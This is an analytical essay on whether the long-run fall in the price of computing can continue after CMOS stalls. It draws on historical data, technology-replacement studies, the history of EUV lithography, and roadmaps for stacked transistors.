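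Sandberg and Bostrom found a similar pattern in McCallum's data. When they fitted 20-year periods separately, the time needed for a tenfold gain clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years. Growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, which they suggest was because manufacturers were selling many cheap home computers with weak processors. Over forty years, these three rates would produce gains of about a billionfold, 40,000-fold and 270 billionfold. So even if a future technology continues the trend as well as past ones did, the range of historical rates leaves a forty-year forecast uncertain by nearly seven orders of magnitude.

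The long-run average has been a better guide than that suggests, however. Suppose a forecaster in 1955 had measured the growth rate of the previous ten years and extended it for fifty. Transistors had only just entered computers and nobody had made an integrated circuit, so the forecast would have relied on technology that did not exist yet. By Nordhaus's fitted rates, it would have been too high by a factor of 33 for 1985 and less than 2 for 1995, and too low by a factor of nearly 3 for 2005. The actual gain over the fifty years was about 17 billion-fold, so an error of a factor of three is small. This is probably the best historical evidence for the continuation assumption, but it is a single case.

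### Was the next technology ready?

A forecaster in 1955 could not have named the integrated circuit, but the companies that later adopted it did not have to wait for its invention. In each of the four replacements Kurzweil describes, the newer technology already worked, and its parts were already in use, before the older one stopped improving.

| Replacement | Years when both appear in Nordhaus's data | Position of the newer technology |
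|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical machines to relays | 1939–1944 | Relays were standard parts in telephone exchanges |
| Relays to vacuum tubes | 1942–1944 | Vacuum tubes were standard parts in radios |
| Vacuum tubes to transistors | 1956–1961 | Transistors were in radios and other niche products |
| Separate transistors to integrated circuits | 1971–1979 | Chips had been in use since the 1960s |

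The evidence is weakest for relays. The relay computers in Nordhaus's data date only from 1939 to 1944, and the first vacuum-tube machines appear in 1942, so relay computers hardly had time to reach the top of an S-curve. Relays and vacuum tubes seem better described as competing ways to build the first automatic computers from parts that other industries already made.

The transistor is a clearer case. It was invented in 1947, only a year after ENIAC, the first electronic automatic computer, and entered computers between 1953 and 1956. In the Edge talk, Kurzweil says that engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum inside, and that transistors were already "waiting in the wings" by then. Tubes may well have been near a physical limit, but the price of computing fell almost as fast between 1955 and 1965 as in the previous decade, so any stall in progress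 was too brief to show up in Nordhaus's data.

Integrated circuits also arrived well before separate transistors had stopped improving. Nordhaus's category starts with the microprocessor in 1971, but Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* describes how Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments made the first chip in 1959. Kilby was reacting to the US Army's Micro-Module programme, which tried to stack separate components into blocks. By 1965 Moore could cite the Apollo moon programme as a demonstration that chips were as reliable as individual transistors.

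People still disagreed about whether chips would be cheaper. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains that a chip with eight transistors was about as likely to work as a single transistor, even though adding transistors seemed to multiply the chances of a fault. Defects take up space, so one defect can ruin two neighbouring transistors about as easily as one. Moore therefore had grounds, both in physics and in products already in use, to expect chips to succeed.

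The integrated circuit also kept transistors and changed how manufacturers made and connected them. A successor to CMOS would probably have to change more than that, since CMOS is a transistor technology. The closest precedent is the move from vacuum tubes to transistors, which replaced the switch itself.

A forecast that relies on a technology already in niche products therefore has four precedents, two of them well documented, but there is much less support for one that relies on a technology nobody has made practical. The 1955 example shows that such a forecast can succeed over several decades. However, the record contains no period when the old technology had stalled and the industry had no replacement, so it provides no evidence of how long such a period would last.

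### How much can four cases prove?

Four successes, or two, are not many. If each replacement had only a 60% chance of keeping the trend going, four in a row would still happen 13% of the time and two 36% of the time. Treating the replacements as repeated trials is generous to the forecasting method, since they involved different kinds of machine, different markets and, in the 1940s, a world war.

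Kurzweil may also have selected the cases after seeing how they turned out. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised this concern in Edge's *Postscript Re* (2000), asking whether such trends can really predict anything or whether people are connecting milestones they chose themselves. Kurzweil's list contains the technologies that succeeded and omits the Micro-Module, which the US Army was backing when Kilby made the first chip. The number of replacements also depends on who is counting. Nordhaus divides the history of computing into seven stages, including calculation by hand, while Kurzweil divides it into five paradigms.

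Selection affects the curve less than it affects the account of how technologies replaced one another. The price of computing fell by the amount Nordhaus reports, whichever technologies one counts. The Micro-Module's failure did not slow the trend, because another approach succeeded. A forecaster who expects some unnamed technology to work needs only one of several to succeed. But a list of successful technologies doesn't show how often all the candidates fail, as might happen if they all ran into the same physical limit.

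Another worry is that Nordhaus measures machines from different periods in different ways. He rates the earliest devices by how fast they add, mid-century machines by formulas based on features such as speed and memory, and recent ones by how fast they run a set of test programs. One of these changes in measure comes at about 1944, the same year as the break, so the break may be an artefact of that change.

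The jump in computing speed in the 1940s is almost certainly real and not a product of the formula used to measure it. The median device in Nordhaus's data went from less than one cycle per second in 1900–1939 to 25,000 in the 1940s, which is too large a change for any choice of formula to produce. Nordhaus also tested the whole chain of measures by having a colleague run 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on an ordinary personal computer. The computer did simple arithmetic 470 billion times as fast as a person working by hand, close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion. If anything, the index understates progress, because early machines could not have done most of what modern ones do at any price.

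The choice of test can still change the growth rate a lot over short periods. Nordhaus compared two sets of test programs on the same 30 computers over 11 months, and performance per dollar improved at 24% a year on one set and 38% on the other. Nobody could explain the difference. If these rates continued, a tenfold gain would take almost ten years on one test and about six on the other.

### Tuomi's critique of Moore's law

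Tuomi argues that the popular forms of Moore's law were never true. Moore's 1965 claim was about the number of components on the chips that were cheapest per component. In 1975 he changed it to a claim about the most complex chips. Other people later applied the name to the power of a processor, then to the power of a whole computer, and then to the price of computing. They also settled on a doubling time of 18 months, which Moore said he had never proposed. Over forty years, doubling every year produces about eight orders of magnitude more growth than doubling every three years, so a "law" defined this loosely could fit almost any record.

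Even Moore's successful forecast of 65,000 components for 1975 looks doubtful. His evidence was a 16,384-bit memory chip that Intel sold for only a few months. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, then calculated as if it had about 64,000. The factor of about 100 that he credited to "cleverness" depends on the 64,000 figure. It would have been 50 with 32,000 components and about 26 with 16,384.

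Tuomi also counted the transistors on Intel's microprocessors. The number doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The results also depend on which date is used for a chip. For example, a 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976 but sold in its largest numbers around 1983.

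Tuomi cites studies from before the 1990s in which the quality-adjusted cost of computers fell by 20 to 30% a year, and converts this to a halving every 45 to 32 months. The correct range is 37 to 23 months, which is still slower than the popular figure of 18 months.

This is a strong case against a regular law but a weaker one against the long-run trend. Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 in 2000 had 42 million. Despite slow and fast periods, the number doubled every 24.5 months on average, very close to Moore's revised figure. Mollick (2006) likewise contrasts the law's actual performance with its reputation as a self-fulfilling prophecy that companies relied on to set production targets.

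Tuomi's economic argument is more relevant to a successor technology. For decades chipmakers could sell nearly everything they learned to make, so technology set the pace of progress, but the pace changed when demand fell short. In the mid-1980s customers bought about a third of what they had predicted, prices collapsed, and Intel left the market for its main memory product because a new generation would have required $400 million in factories. The speed ratings of Intel's processors did not rise for about three and a half years from 1982. These events overlap with the slow decade in Nordhaus's data, though they came too late to explain all of it. They also fit Sandberg and Bostrom's view that markets are the more likely cause of a slowdown.

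### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, repeating that pressure to find a new paradigm grows as limits become apparent and pointing to dozens of projects on three-dimensional computing, several of which had small working systems. Kurzweil had also answered the general objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as when rabbits reach a new continent. Kurzweil argues that the resources behind computing's growth are accumulated technical knowledge and human ingenuity, and that the physical limits on computation will not matter this century.

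Naming a technology at least gives engineers something to check. But a small laboratory system is much less developed than the transistor was when it replaced the vacuum tube, since companies were already manufacturing and selling transistors by then.

The reply also doesn't address the rate of improvement. The New York Review of Books quotes Kurzweil as expecting another technology to take over from silicon "without missing a beat". The economist Arnold Kling objects that Kurzweil lists several technologies that might do this but gives no reason why any of them should get cheaper at the old rate. Economists consider it dangerous to project a series from its past during a structural change, and a new basis for computing would be such a change.

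### After Dennard scaling

The best recent test of the pressure argument came around 2005, when Dennard scaling ended. One of the main sources of improvement had run out, and chipmakers had strong reasons to find others.

Chip designers found several ways to keep increasing computing power, all still using CMOS. General-purpose processors (CPUs) gained more cores, each of which can work on a separate task. GPUs turned out to suit machine learning and became common for it from about 2010. Google designed its tensor processing units for the matrix calculations in machine learning and began offering them to outside customers in 2018. Designers also turned to low-precision arithmetic, for which Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the fastest gains.

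Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. For CPUs, they used standard tests that time real programs, measuring both how fast a machine finishes one task and how many tasks it finishes in a given time. From 2000 to 2022, the cost of running many tasks fell roughly 500-fold, but that of running a single task quickly fell only about 20-fold. After 2015, the cost of fast single-task performance on floating-point work rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that slower technical progress, demand from uses such as AI, and chip shortages may have contributed.

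The table converts Coyle and Hampton's average rates into the years needed for a tenfold fall in price. The combined figures depend on how much computing moved from CPUs to GPUs, which nobody has measured well, so they tried three assumptions.

| Type of chip | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 5.1 | 11 | 71 |
| GPUs | – | 7 | 12 |
| Combined, GPUs reach 5% of use | 5.1 | 11 | 54 |
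| Combined, GPU share follows supercomputers (45%) | 5.2 | 10 | 17 |
| Combined, GPUs reach 50% of use | 5.1 | 11 | 12 |

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the long-run decline in cost continued, slowing only from the mid-2010s. Their figures fit an earlier slowdown better, since the rate of decline roughly halves after 2005 under all three assumptions. The CPU tests over-represent expensive servers, and the GPU figures use 32-bit arithmetic, so the price of the low-precision arithmetic used in AI probably fell faster. Still, a forecaster who extended the 2000–2005 rate to 2022 would have expected a gain of about 2,000-fold. The gain was about 30-fold even if GPUs reached half of all use, so the forecast would have been about 70 times too high after 17 years.

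This is a much worse result than the 1955 forecaster would have had, even though no new kind of switch was needed. Pressure produced alternatives, as Kurzweil and Sandberg and Bostrom would have predicted, but most of them helped with only some kinds of work. The overall rate of improvement had not recovered by 2022.

The work that benefited most consists of many similar operations that can run at the same time, and it has enough customers. Tuomi describes how chipmakers in the mid-1960s struggled to design hundreds of new parts a week, some in volumes of only 10 to 100. The microprocessor solved this problem because one design could serve many customers, who then wrote software for their own needs. A specialised chip suits fewer uses, so it makes commercial sense only if one type of calculation has a large market. Games had such a market, and AI now has an even larger one. A scientific program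 with few users, or one whose steps must run in order, has mostly had to rely on CPUs.

A forecast about AI can therefore use the faster GPU trend as long as AI remains a large market and continues to need similar calculations, but forecasts about other uses of computing need their own evidence. Writing about brain emulation in 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that scientists were already getting good results from chips made for games, but worried that the mass market might turn towards hardware that suits emulation less well, such as chips that give up processing power to save electricity.

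## How do new technologies replace old ones?

The basic technology of computing has changed too few times to show how such changes usually happen. The technologies used in lamps, printers, screens and other products have changed more often, and researchers have used these cases to test the theory of replacement behind many forecasts of computing power.

### The standard picture

The consultant Richard Foster popularised the theory in the 1986 book *Innovation*. According to *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020), Foster argued that early research on a new technology brings little visible improvement because engineers are still finding out which approaches fail. Once they know enough, the same amount of research produces much larger gains. Eventually the technology nears a physical limit or the limit of its basic design, and each further gain takes more research. A chart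 of performance against research effort is therefore shaped like an S.

The new technology follows its own S-curve. It performs worse than the old technology at first, improves faster as the old one levels off, overtakes it once and ends higher. A series of such curves produces the long, unbroken rise that Kurzweil describes.

The continuation assumption relies on this picture to claim that a successor will overtake CMOS before CMOS stalls, that buyers will switch once it overtakes, and that the steep part of its curve will be about as steep as that of CMOS. But the picture conflicts with the claim that a successor starts at a competitive level. It also doesn't show whether a successor is physically possible or which kinds of work it would speed up.

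A successor that starts out behind the existing technology has to improve faster than the trend to avoid a gap. Suppose that CMOS improves tenfold every five years until 2036 and then stops, and that a successor goes on sale in 2026 with a hundredth of CMOS's computing per dollar. CMOS will improve 100-fold in those ten years, so the successor has to improve 10,000-fold to match it by 2036, or tenfold every two and a half years.

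Foster's curve plots performance against effort, while forecasters of computing usually plot it against time, and the two curves can have very different shapes. If companies keep raising their research budgets, performance can rise steadily for years after each research dollar has begun to yield less improvement. If they cut their budgets, performance can level off even though plenty of improvement is still possible. So if the price of computing stops falling for a while, the cause could be either that engineers have run out of ideas or that companies have cut research spending.

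### Tests on 14 and 36 technologies

The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the standard picture in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They followed 14 technologies in the markets for computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. They defined a technology as a platform based on one scientific principle, so inkjet and laser printing counted as separate technologies and a better inkjet nozzle counted as progress within inkjet printing. They compared rival technologies on the measure that mattered most to ordinary buyers, such as resolution for printers and speed for data transfer.

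Performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, rather than following a single S-curve. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once, while others never did.

In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) extended the work to 36 technologies in seven markets, adding lighting, music recording and painkillers. They followed the technologies for about fifty years on average. Because they included every technology ever sold in those markets, even those that never left a small niche, Lanier's worry that Kurzweil picked the successful milestones applies much less to their sample.

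They measured each technology by the best product on sale. The table converts their percentages into numbers of technologies.

| Standard picture | Result for the 36 technologies |
|---|---|
| The new technology starts below the old one | 17 started below the leading technology and 19 above it |
| It overtakes the old one | 20 overtook the leader and 16 did not |
| It does so only once | In four cases, technologies overtook each other more than once |
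| It improves along an S-curve | Most had long flat periods and occasional large jumps |

Only six of the 17 technologies that started below the leader ever overtook it, which is poor support for a forecast that assumes an inferior newcomer will reliably catch up. The overall total of 20 out of 36 slightly understates how often new technologies overtake a leader, because the 36 include the first technology in each of the seven markets, which had no rival in the data when it appeared. If none of those seven is among the 20, the rate is 20 out of 29, or 69%.

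The standard picture can fail badly, as it did for lighting. Gas-discharge lamps, which pass a current through low-pressure gas, did not improve for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which use high-pressure gas. After almost twenty years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again. Someone studying them before that improvement could easily have concluded that they had reached their limit. Ordinary incandescent bulbs also outsold better-performing lamps for decades.

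Part of the jumpiness comes from tracking the best product on sale, since that record can rise only when a better product is released. But new products come out too often for this to explain flat periods of twenty years. Sood and Tellis also spread improvement evenly across years when they had only the total for the whole period, which would hide jumps.

A bigger problem for forecasters is that the main results are about performance rather than performance per dollar. The two can differ a lot, since 88% of the technologies that started below the leader were also more expensive. For printers, Sood and Tellis could repeat the analysis with resolution per dollar. Every new printer technology was more expensive than the leader when it came out, and only one overtook the leader, when inkjet printers passed dot-matrix printers in 1987. Across the whole sample, a technology that started cheaper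 than the leader was more likely to overtake it.

New technologies also took longer to succeed in the market than in performance. In the statistical model, the risk that a firm selling the new technology would displace the market leader lagged about ten years behind the risk that the technology would take the lead in performance. Sood and Tellis tested how well the model could predict when these events would happen for technologies it had not been fitted to. Its average error ranged from about half a year to six years, depending on the event and on whether they updated the forecast annually. These technologies had all reached the market already, and the model does not attempt the harder problem of predicting when a laboratory device will do so.

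### Disk drives and self-fulfilling forecasts

In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), Clayton Christensen, a business scholar later famous for his theory of disruptive innovation, studied why technologies level off. He examined the history of individual components in the disk-drive industry, including the heads that read and write data. Older heads used ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. The expected replacement was the thin-film head, made with methods similar to those used for chips.

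Disk drive makers disagreed about when ferrite heads would reach their limit. IBM switched to thin-film heads early, while Fujitsu and Hitachi kept refining ferrite heads and packed data far more densely than IBM had when it switched. Progress with the same component therefore levelled off at different densities in different companies. If ferrite itself had set the limit, those densities should have been about the same.

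Christensen concluded that a technology may stop progressing because managers forecast that it is maturing. Managers who expect an old technology to level off move their engineers to the new one, and the old one then levels off because nobody is working on it. Companies that switched early and aggressively to new components had no strategic advantage over those that concentrated on getting more out of the old ones.

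Gans and colleagues build a similar idea into a simple model of start-ups. They treat the S-curve as a range of possible outcomes that depend on how long a company explores a technology before exploiting it. In the model, an early success can trap a company, because a company with something profitable to protect has less to gain from exploring further.

The main example is two electric-car companies that used lithium-ion batteries. Better Place accepted the batteries of the late 2000s as they were and built stations where drivers could swap an empty battery for a full one. Tesla began with a luxury car, whose buyers cared less about price, and kept developing the batteries. Battery costs fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. Better Place sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. The example shows that two companies can fare very differently with the same technology, but it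 is weaker evidence that the technology had two different curves, because Better Place closed before most of the later progress.

Christensen's evidence supports the conclusion that engineers often stop well before they reach a physical limit. Gans and colleagues go further and suggest that strategy, not fundamental physical limits, constrains long-run performance. That may be true of a start-up over ten years, but it can't be true of a forecast that runs for long enough, because no strategy will get a technology past a physical limit.

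CMOS may last longer than people expect, because some company will keep improving it after others have given up. Computing would then keep getting cheaper without a successor. But these improvements could also hold back a successor, which would have to compete with better chips for customers. A company that can still sell improved CMOS also has less reason to fund research into replacing it.

Chipmakers could also make the opposite mistake, deciding too early that CMOS is finished and moving their money elsewhere. CMOS might then stall before anything can replace it, making the forecast of a stall self-fulfilling. Kurzweil's argument that pressure produces a replacement once the limits are in sight leaves out this possibility. Shifting research money speeds up the new technology and slows down the old one, and the price of computing depends on which effect is larger.

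### Two computers meant to replace silicon

In the 1970s and early 1980s, IBM tried to build a computer out of Josephson junctions, switches made from two superconductors with a very thin barrier between them. The junctions switched much faster than the transistors of the time and used very little power. But superconductors carry current without resistance only when they are cold enough, so IBM's circuits had to be kept at about four degrees above absolute zero.

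IBM's researchers made working logic circuits but struggled to make the fast memory chip that the computer needed. In 1983 they expected a redesign to delay the project by about two years. IBM ended the programme that year because silicon would have improved so much during the delay that the new machine no longer seemed worth the cost. If silicon doubles in performance every two years, a two-year delay halves a competing technology's lead.

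Gallium arsenide got further, into a finished supercomputer. Electrons move through this semiconductor more easily than through silicon, and Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, chose it for the Cray-3. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ordered the first machine but cancelled in 1991 after delays. Cray's company finished the first Cray-3 in 1993, lent it to a research centre because there was no buyer, and went bankrupt in 1995. The tightly packed circuit modules had been very hard to make, and by the time they worked, customers could get similar performance from silicon machines, including ones that combined many cheap processors.

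Both projects lost to silicon that was still improving, as did the unconventional computers that Brooks describes. Neither failed because its devices were physically impossible. The two failures are therefore better evidence about how new technologies compete before CMOS stalls than about how they compete afterward.

### X-rays and extreme ultraviolet light

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography, which projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer covered in light-sensitive chemicals. Finer patterns need light with a shorter wavelength. According to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), the industry understood as early as the 1980s the limits of the deep ultraviolet light it was adopting, and began looking for a replacement decades before it needed one.

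The leading candidate then was X-ray proximity lithography, which IBM and the Japanese company NTT investigated for making chips. They eventually abandoned it because they could not solve the problems of making its masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern.

The technology that succeeded attracted much less enthusiasm. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, who also worked at NTT, presented images made by reflecting soft X-rays, which have longer wavelengths than those used in proximity lithography. The audience did not seem to believe the result. That year, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed a similar method to the US government, but reviewers rejected it, writing that silicon chips "would never" need 0.1-micrometre features. Chipmakers were making smaller features than that by the early 2000s, although with conventional ultraviolet light.

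In 1993 the researchers renamed their method extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. VerWey explains that the new name removed the association with X-ray lithography, which had not worked, and made the method sound like an extension of the successful deep ultraviolet lithography.

Around 2001, the companies backing EUV expected to make chips with it from about the middle of that decade. The first devices containing such chips went on sale in 2019. How long the development took depends on where one starts counting:

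| Starting point | Year | Years until the first products |
|---|---|---|
| US researchers begin studying soft X-rays for imaging | 1981 | 38 |
| Kinoshita presents his first results | 1986 | 33 |
| Intel approves $200 million for research | 1992 | 27 |
| The Dutch company ASML starts its EUV programme | 1997 | 22 |
| ASML ships machines that it calls ready for production | 2013 | 6 |

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality* describes the work as a 20-year journey, which fits the start date that *Making EUV*, also from ASML, gives for the company's own programme. But a forecaster in 1986 would have had to wait 33 years, and one who trusted the label "production-ready" in 2013 would have been six years early.

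The main cause of the later delays was a weak light source. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a powerful laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and guide the light with nearly perfect mirrors. If too little light reaches the wafer, each exposure takes longer, so the machine processes fewer wafers an hour and the chips cost too much.

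Nanowerk (2014) put the power of the EUV light source at 10 to 15 watts. High-volume manufacturing needed at least 100 to 125 watts, and the final goal was 250. The industry and governments had by then spent some $15 billion to $20 billion on EUV. *Why EUV Is So Difficult*, in Semiconductor Engineering, explains that the machines could already print tiny features, but not fast enough to be economical. EUV therefore worked in the laboratory but needed about ten times as much power to be practical.

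After the light source improved, ASML's machines reached 140 wafers an hour in its own factory by 2018, up from 104 a year earlier. This jump after a long wait resembles what Sood and Tellis found in other markets.

Transistors kept shrinking despite the delay because chipmakers kept using the old light in a new way. Its wavelength was 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, so they exposed the same layer of a chip several times to build up a finer pattern. IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening* notes that these repeated exposures can add significantly to manufacturing costs. EUV's delay of more than ten years might therefore be visible in a chart of those costs, though it would hardly be visible in a chart of transistor counts.

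### Applying these cases to a successor to CMOS

The history of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography gives some support to extrapolating trends without naming a technology. The technology most expected to succeed failed, and experts dismissed EUV, but the industry still used EUV to reach a shorter wavelength. A forecaster in the early 1980s who tried to name the successor would probably have chosen the wrong one, but would have been right to expect one.

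If a successor to CMOS took as long as EUV did to get from first presented results to first products, 33 years, a device first shown in 2026 would go on sale in 2059. If CMOS stalled in 2036, there would be 23 years without a replacement, and by 2059 a forecast of tenfold growth every five years would be about 40,000 times too high.

This is only one case, and 33 years could be too long or too short. Chipmakers could manage without EUV for a while, so it was less urgent than a successor to CMOS would be. A real stall would bring in more money sooner. However, money was probably not the main obstacle by 2014, when EUV had already received billions of dollars and its light source was still about ten times too weak. EUV also changed only one step in making chips. It left the silicon transistor, processor designs and existing software in place, and a successor to CMOS might need to replace some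 of these. A successor that is still only a laboratory device therefore seems more likely to need decades than years.

Technologies still in the laboratory are also less likely to succeed than those in the 36-technology study. Sood and Tellis point out that they could observe only technologies that entered a market. X-ray proximity lithography and IBM's superconducting computer never did, so failures like these do not lower the study's success rate. For a device that nobody has sold yet, a forecaster should use a figure lower than 20 in 36, though the study provides no way to estimate how much lower.

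The ten-year lag in the light bulb market may not carry over to computing. A company that spends billions on data centres has a strong reason to compare the cost of each operation and switch to cheaper hardware, whereas a household has less reason to compare light bulbs. But a new computing technology may need new software, which a new light bulb does not. The lag is therefore a rough guide for a successor that runs existing programs badly, and probably too long for one that runs them well.

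None of the seven markets was for processors. The closest was computer memory, which had nine technologies, from punched cards to holographic storage. It accounted for two of the four cases in which technologies overtook each other repeatedly. Many competing technologies also coexisted, such as dot-matrix, laser and inkjet printers. A successor to CMOS might similarly share the market with it.

The studies give no reason to expect a new technology to improve at the same rate as the one it replaces, or even steadily. The price of computing has fallen fairly smoothly because it reflects many separate improvements in lithography, chip design and manufacturing. When one stalled, others usually made up for it. A young technology may depend on solving a single hard problem, such as the light source in EUV lithography.

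If a successor technology improves 100-fold in a single jump every ten years, its average growth equals a steady tenfold rise every five years. But a forecast based on the steady rate will be almost 100 times too high just before each jump. That error is serious in a ten-year forecast, but over forty years the average rate matters more.

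## What could succeed today's chips?

Unlike EUV, a successor to CMOS would have to change the transistor or do without it. Researchers have worked on candidates for decades. The industry's roadmap, published by the engineering society IEEE, separates those that extend CMOS from those that would replace it. IEEE's *Beyond CMOS* defines "More Moore" as improving CMOS with new materials and manufacturing methods, and "Beyond CMOS" as processing information by a mechanism other than switching electric charge through a transistor.

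IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) also treats extensions of CMOS differently from replacements for it. For extensions, it describes a More Moore chapter that sets requirements for mass production over 15 years, including power, performance, area and cost. For replacements, the Beyond CMOS chapter surveys devices for their long-range potential and identifies the scientific problems that stop the industry from backing them. A forecaster can therefore check predictions about extensions against production requirements, but has only a survey of research for checking predictions about replacements.

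### What a successor has to match

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, gives a rough idea of the standard a successor would have to meet, though that standard will be higher by the time one arrives.

| Requirement | The H100's level | What a test of one device leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second | Whether billions of devices can work in step |
| Energy per operation | About 0.7 trillionths of a joule | The energy used by wires, memory and cooling |
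| Density | 80 billion transistors on 814 mm² | How closely devices and their wires can fit together |
| Error rate | Errors are rare enough for very long calculations | How errors build up over a long calculation |
| Memory and communication | 3.35 terabytes a second to and from main memory | Almost everything |
| Manufacturing yield | High enough for mass production | Whether the next billion devices will work |
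| Cost | About $26,000 | Almost everything |
| Usable software | Runs most AI software | Everything |

A technology can produce good individual devices but still have too low a yield, the share of products that work, to make chips. If 94% of transistors work, a circuit that needs 100 of them will work only 0.2% of the time. For a circuit of a billion transistors to have an even chance of working, no more than about one transistor in 1.4 billion can fail. Designers relax this requirement by adding spare parts, but a few hundred devices are still far too few to test whether a technology meets it.

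Wires limit how much energy better switches could save. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reported that chips spent 30 to 60% of their energy on wires and on the repeaters that boost signals along them. Even if every other part used no energy, a chip's total energy use would fall by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.3.

Markov also points out that CMOS keeps improving without new devices. One mathematical method for sizing a chip's components cut the power use of some Intel chips by 30%.

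A successor that falls short of this standard can still be useful for one kind of work. Markov cites specialised silicon chips that sped up simulations of biological molecules 100-fold and made video decoding 500 times more efficient. Such chips need a large enough market, and they often cannot adapt to new algorithms.

### Stacking silicon transistors

The extension of CMOS closest to production is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. CMOS circuits pair two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, which switch on at opposite signals. Chipmakers now place the two side by side, while a CFET stacks one on top of the other so that the pair takes up less of the chip's surface. Because CFETs compute in the same way as today's transistors, they could speed up general computing as well as AI.

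EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025) lists a 101-stage ring oscillator from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the first of its kind made from CFETs. A ring oscillator is a loop of inverters, circuits that flip a 1 to a 0 and a 0 to a 1. With an odd number of inverters, the signal never settles, which shows that many transistors can work together and how fast they switch. Each inverter needs at least two transistors, so TSMC had at least 202 working in one circuit.

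Samsung has made stacked transistors, called CFETs, small enough for a commercial chip. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) reports a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, measured from one transistor's gate to the next. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chipmakers, expects CFETs to have the same pitch when they enter production, possibly around 2033. Intel showed inverters at a 45-nanometre pitch that worked on supplies from 0.3 to 1 volt.

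The lower transistor is hard to build and connect. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes a new way to connect it from the back of the wafer. The share of lower transistors that survived manufacturing rose from 45% to 85%, and they carried five times as much current as before. This is rapid progress, but the 85% yield was achieved in a laboratory.

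IBM is more optimistic about dates. Its *What is a nanostack?* describes a stacked design with nearly twice the transistor density of IBM's 2-nanometre technology. The company projects a 50% gain in speed and 70% lower energy use, and expects the design to keep logic chips improving to 2040. According to Converge Digest, IBM thinks commercial manufacturing could begin within about five years. IBM still lists heat transfer, inspection and design software among the problems to solve.

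Even if stacking arrives on time, it will not restore the old pace. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the expected gate pitch and the height of a standard cell, the basic block designers use to build logic. The product of the two is a common measure of logic area. The last column of the table compares each generation's density with 2026's.

| Generation | Expected year | Gate pitch × cell height (nm) | Relative density |
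|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 × 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 × 98 | 1.5 |
| A7, possibly with CFETs | 2033 | 42 × 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 × 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 | 3.2 |

Density rises about 3.2-fold in twelve years, which means it doubles about every seven years. Doubling every two years would give a 64-fold gain over the same period. The generation names obscure this slower pace, since going from "N2" to "A3" suggests a shrink from 2 nanometres to 0.3. Products now entering the market fit the slower pace. According to the VLSI Symposium's summary, TSMC's A16 process, due for mass production in late 2026, is 8 to 10% denser than the company's enhanced 2-nanometre process. It also makes circuits 8 to 10% faster at the same power, or cuts power by 15 to 20%.

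Price-performance can still improve faster than density, as it has with low-precision arithmetic. But a forecaster who expects tenfold growth every five years after 2030 can't attribute much of it to smaller or stacked silicon transistors.

### Why twice the density does not mean half the cost

When a transistor shrinks, the factory can print more of them in the same number of steps. When transistors go into a second layer, the factory has to repeat some of the steps. Suppose that a share s of the cost of processing a wafer goes into steps that each layer needs, and that the rest, such as the final wiring, happens once. With n layers, the cost per transistor relative to a single layer is

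(1 − s + s·n) / n

If s is 60%, two layers cost 1.6 times as much as one and hold twice as many transistors, so the cost per transistor falls by only 20%. Adding more layers can't bring it below 60% of the original cost.

Defects reduce the saving further. If each layer of a chip has a 90% chance of being free of fatal defects, a two-layer chip has an 81% chance and a four-layer chip has a 66% chance. The last column of this table is the cost divided by the share of chips that work.

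| Layers | Cost per transistor before defects | Cost per transistor in working chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 89% |
| 4 | 70% | 96% |
| 8 | 65% | 136% |

Two or three layers work best in this example, and eight cost more than one. A manufacturer could instead use stacking to fit the same circuit onto a smaller chip. Each layer would then have less area for stray defects to hit, so the yield need not fall and a second layer could still save the full 20%. But stacking adds its own defects, for example when layers do not line up. If these ruined one chip in five, the saving would disappear.

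The real value of s depends on the method. imec explains that in the monolithic method, engineers shape both transistors in one sequence of steps, which avoids much of the repetition but requires cutting and filling very deep, narrow structures. In the sequential method, they make the two transistors separately. Each step is simpler, but some critical steps happen twice, and turning the wafer over distorts it and makes alignment harder. imec expects the monolithic method to reach the industry first.

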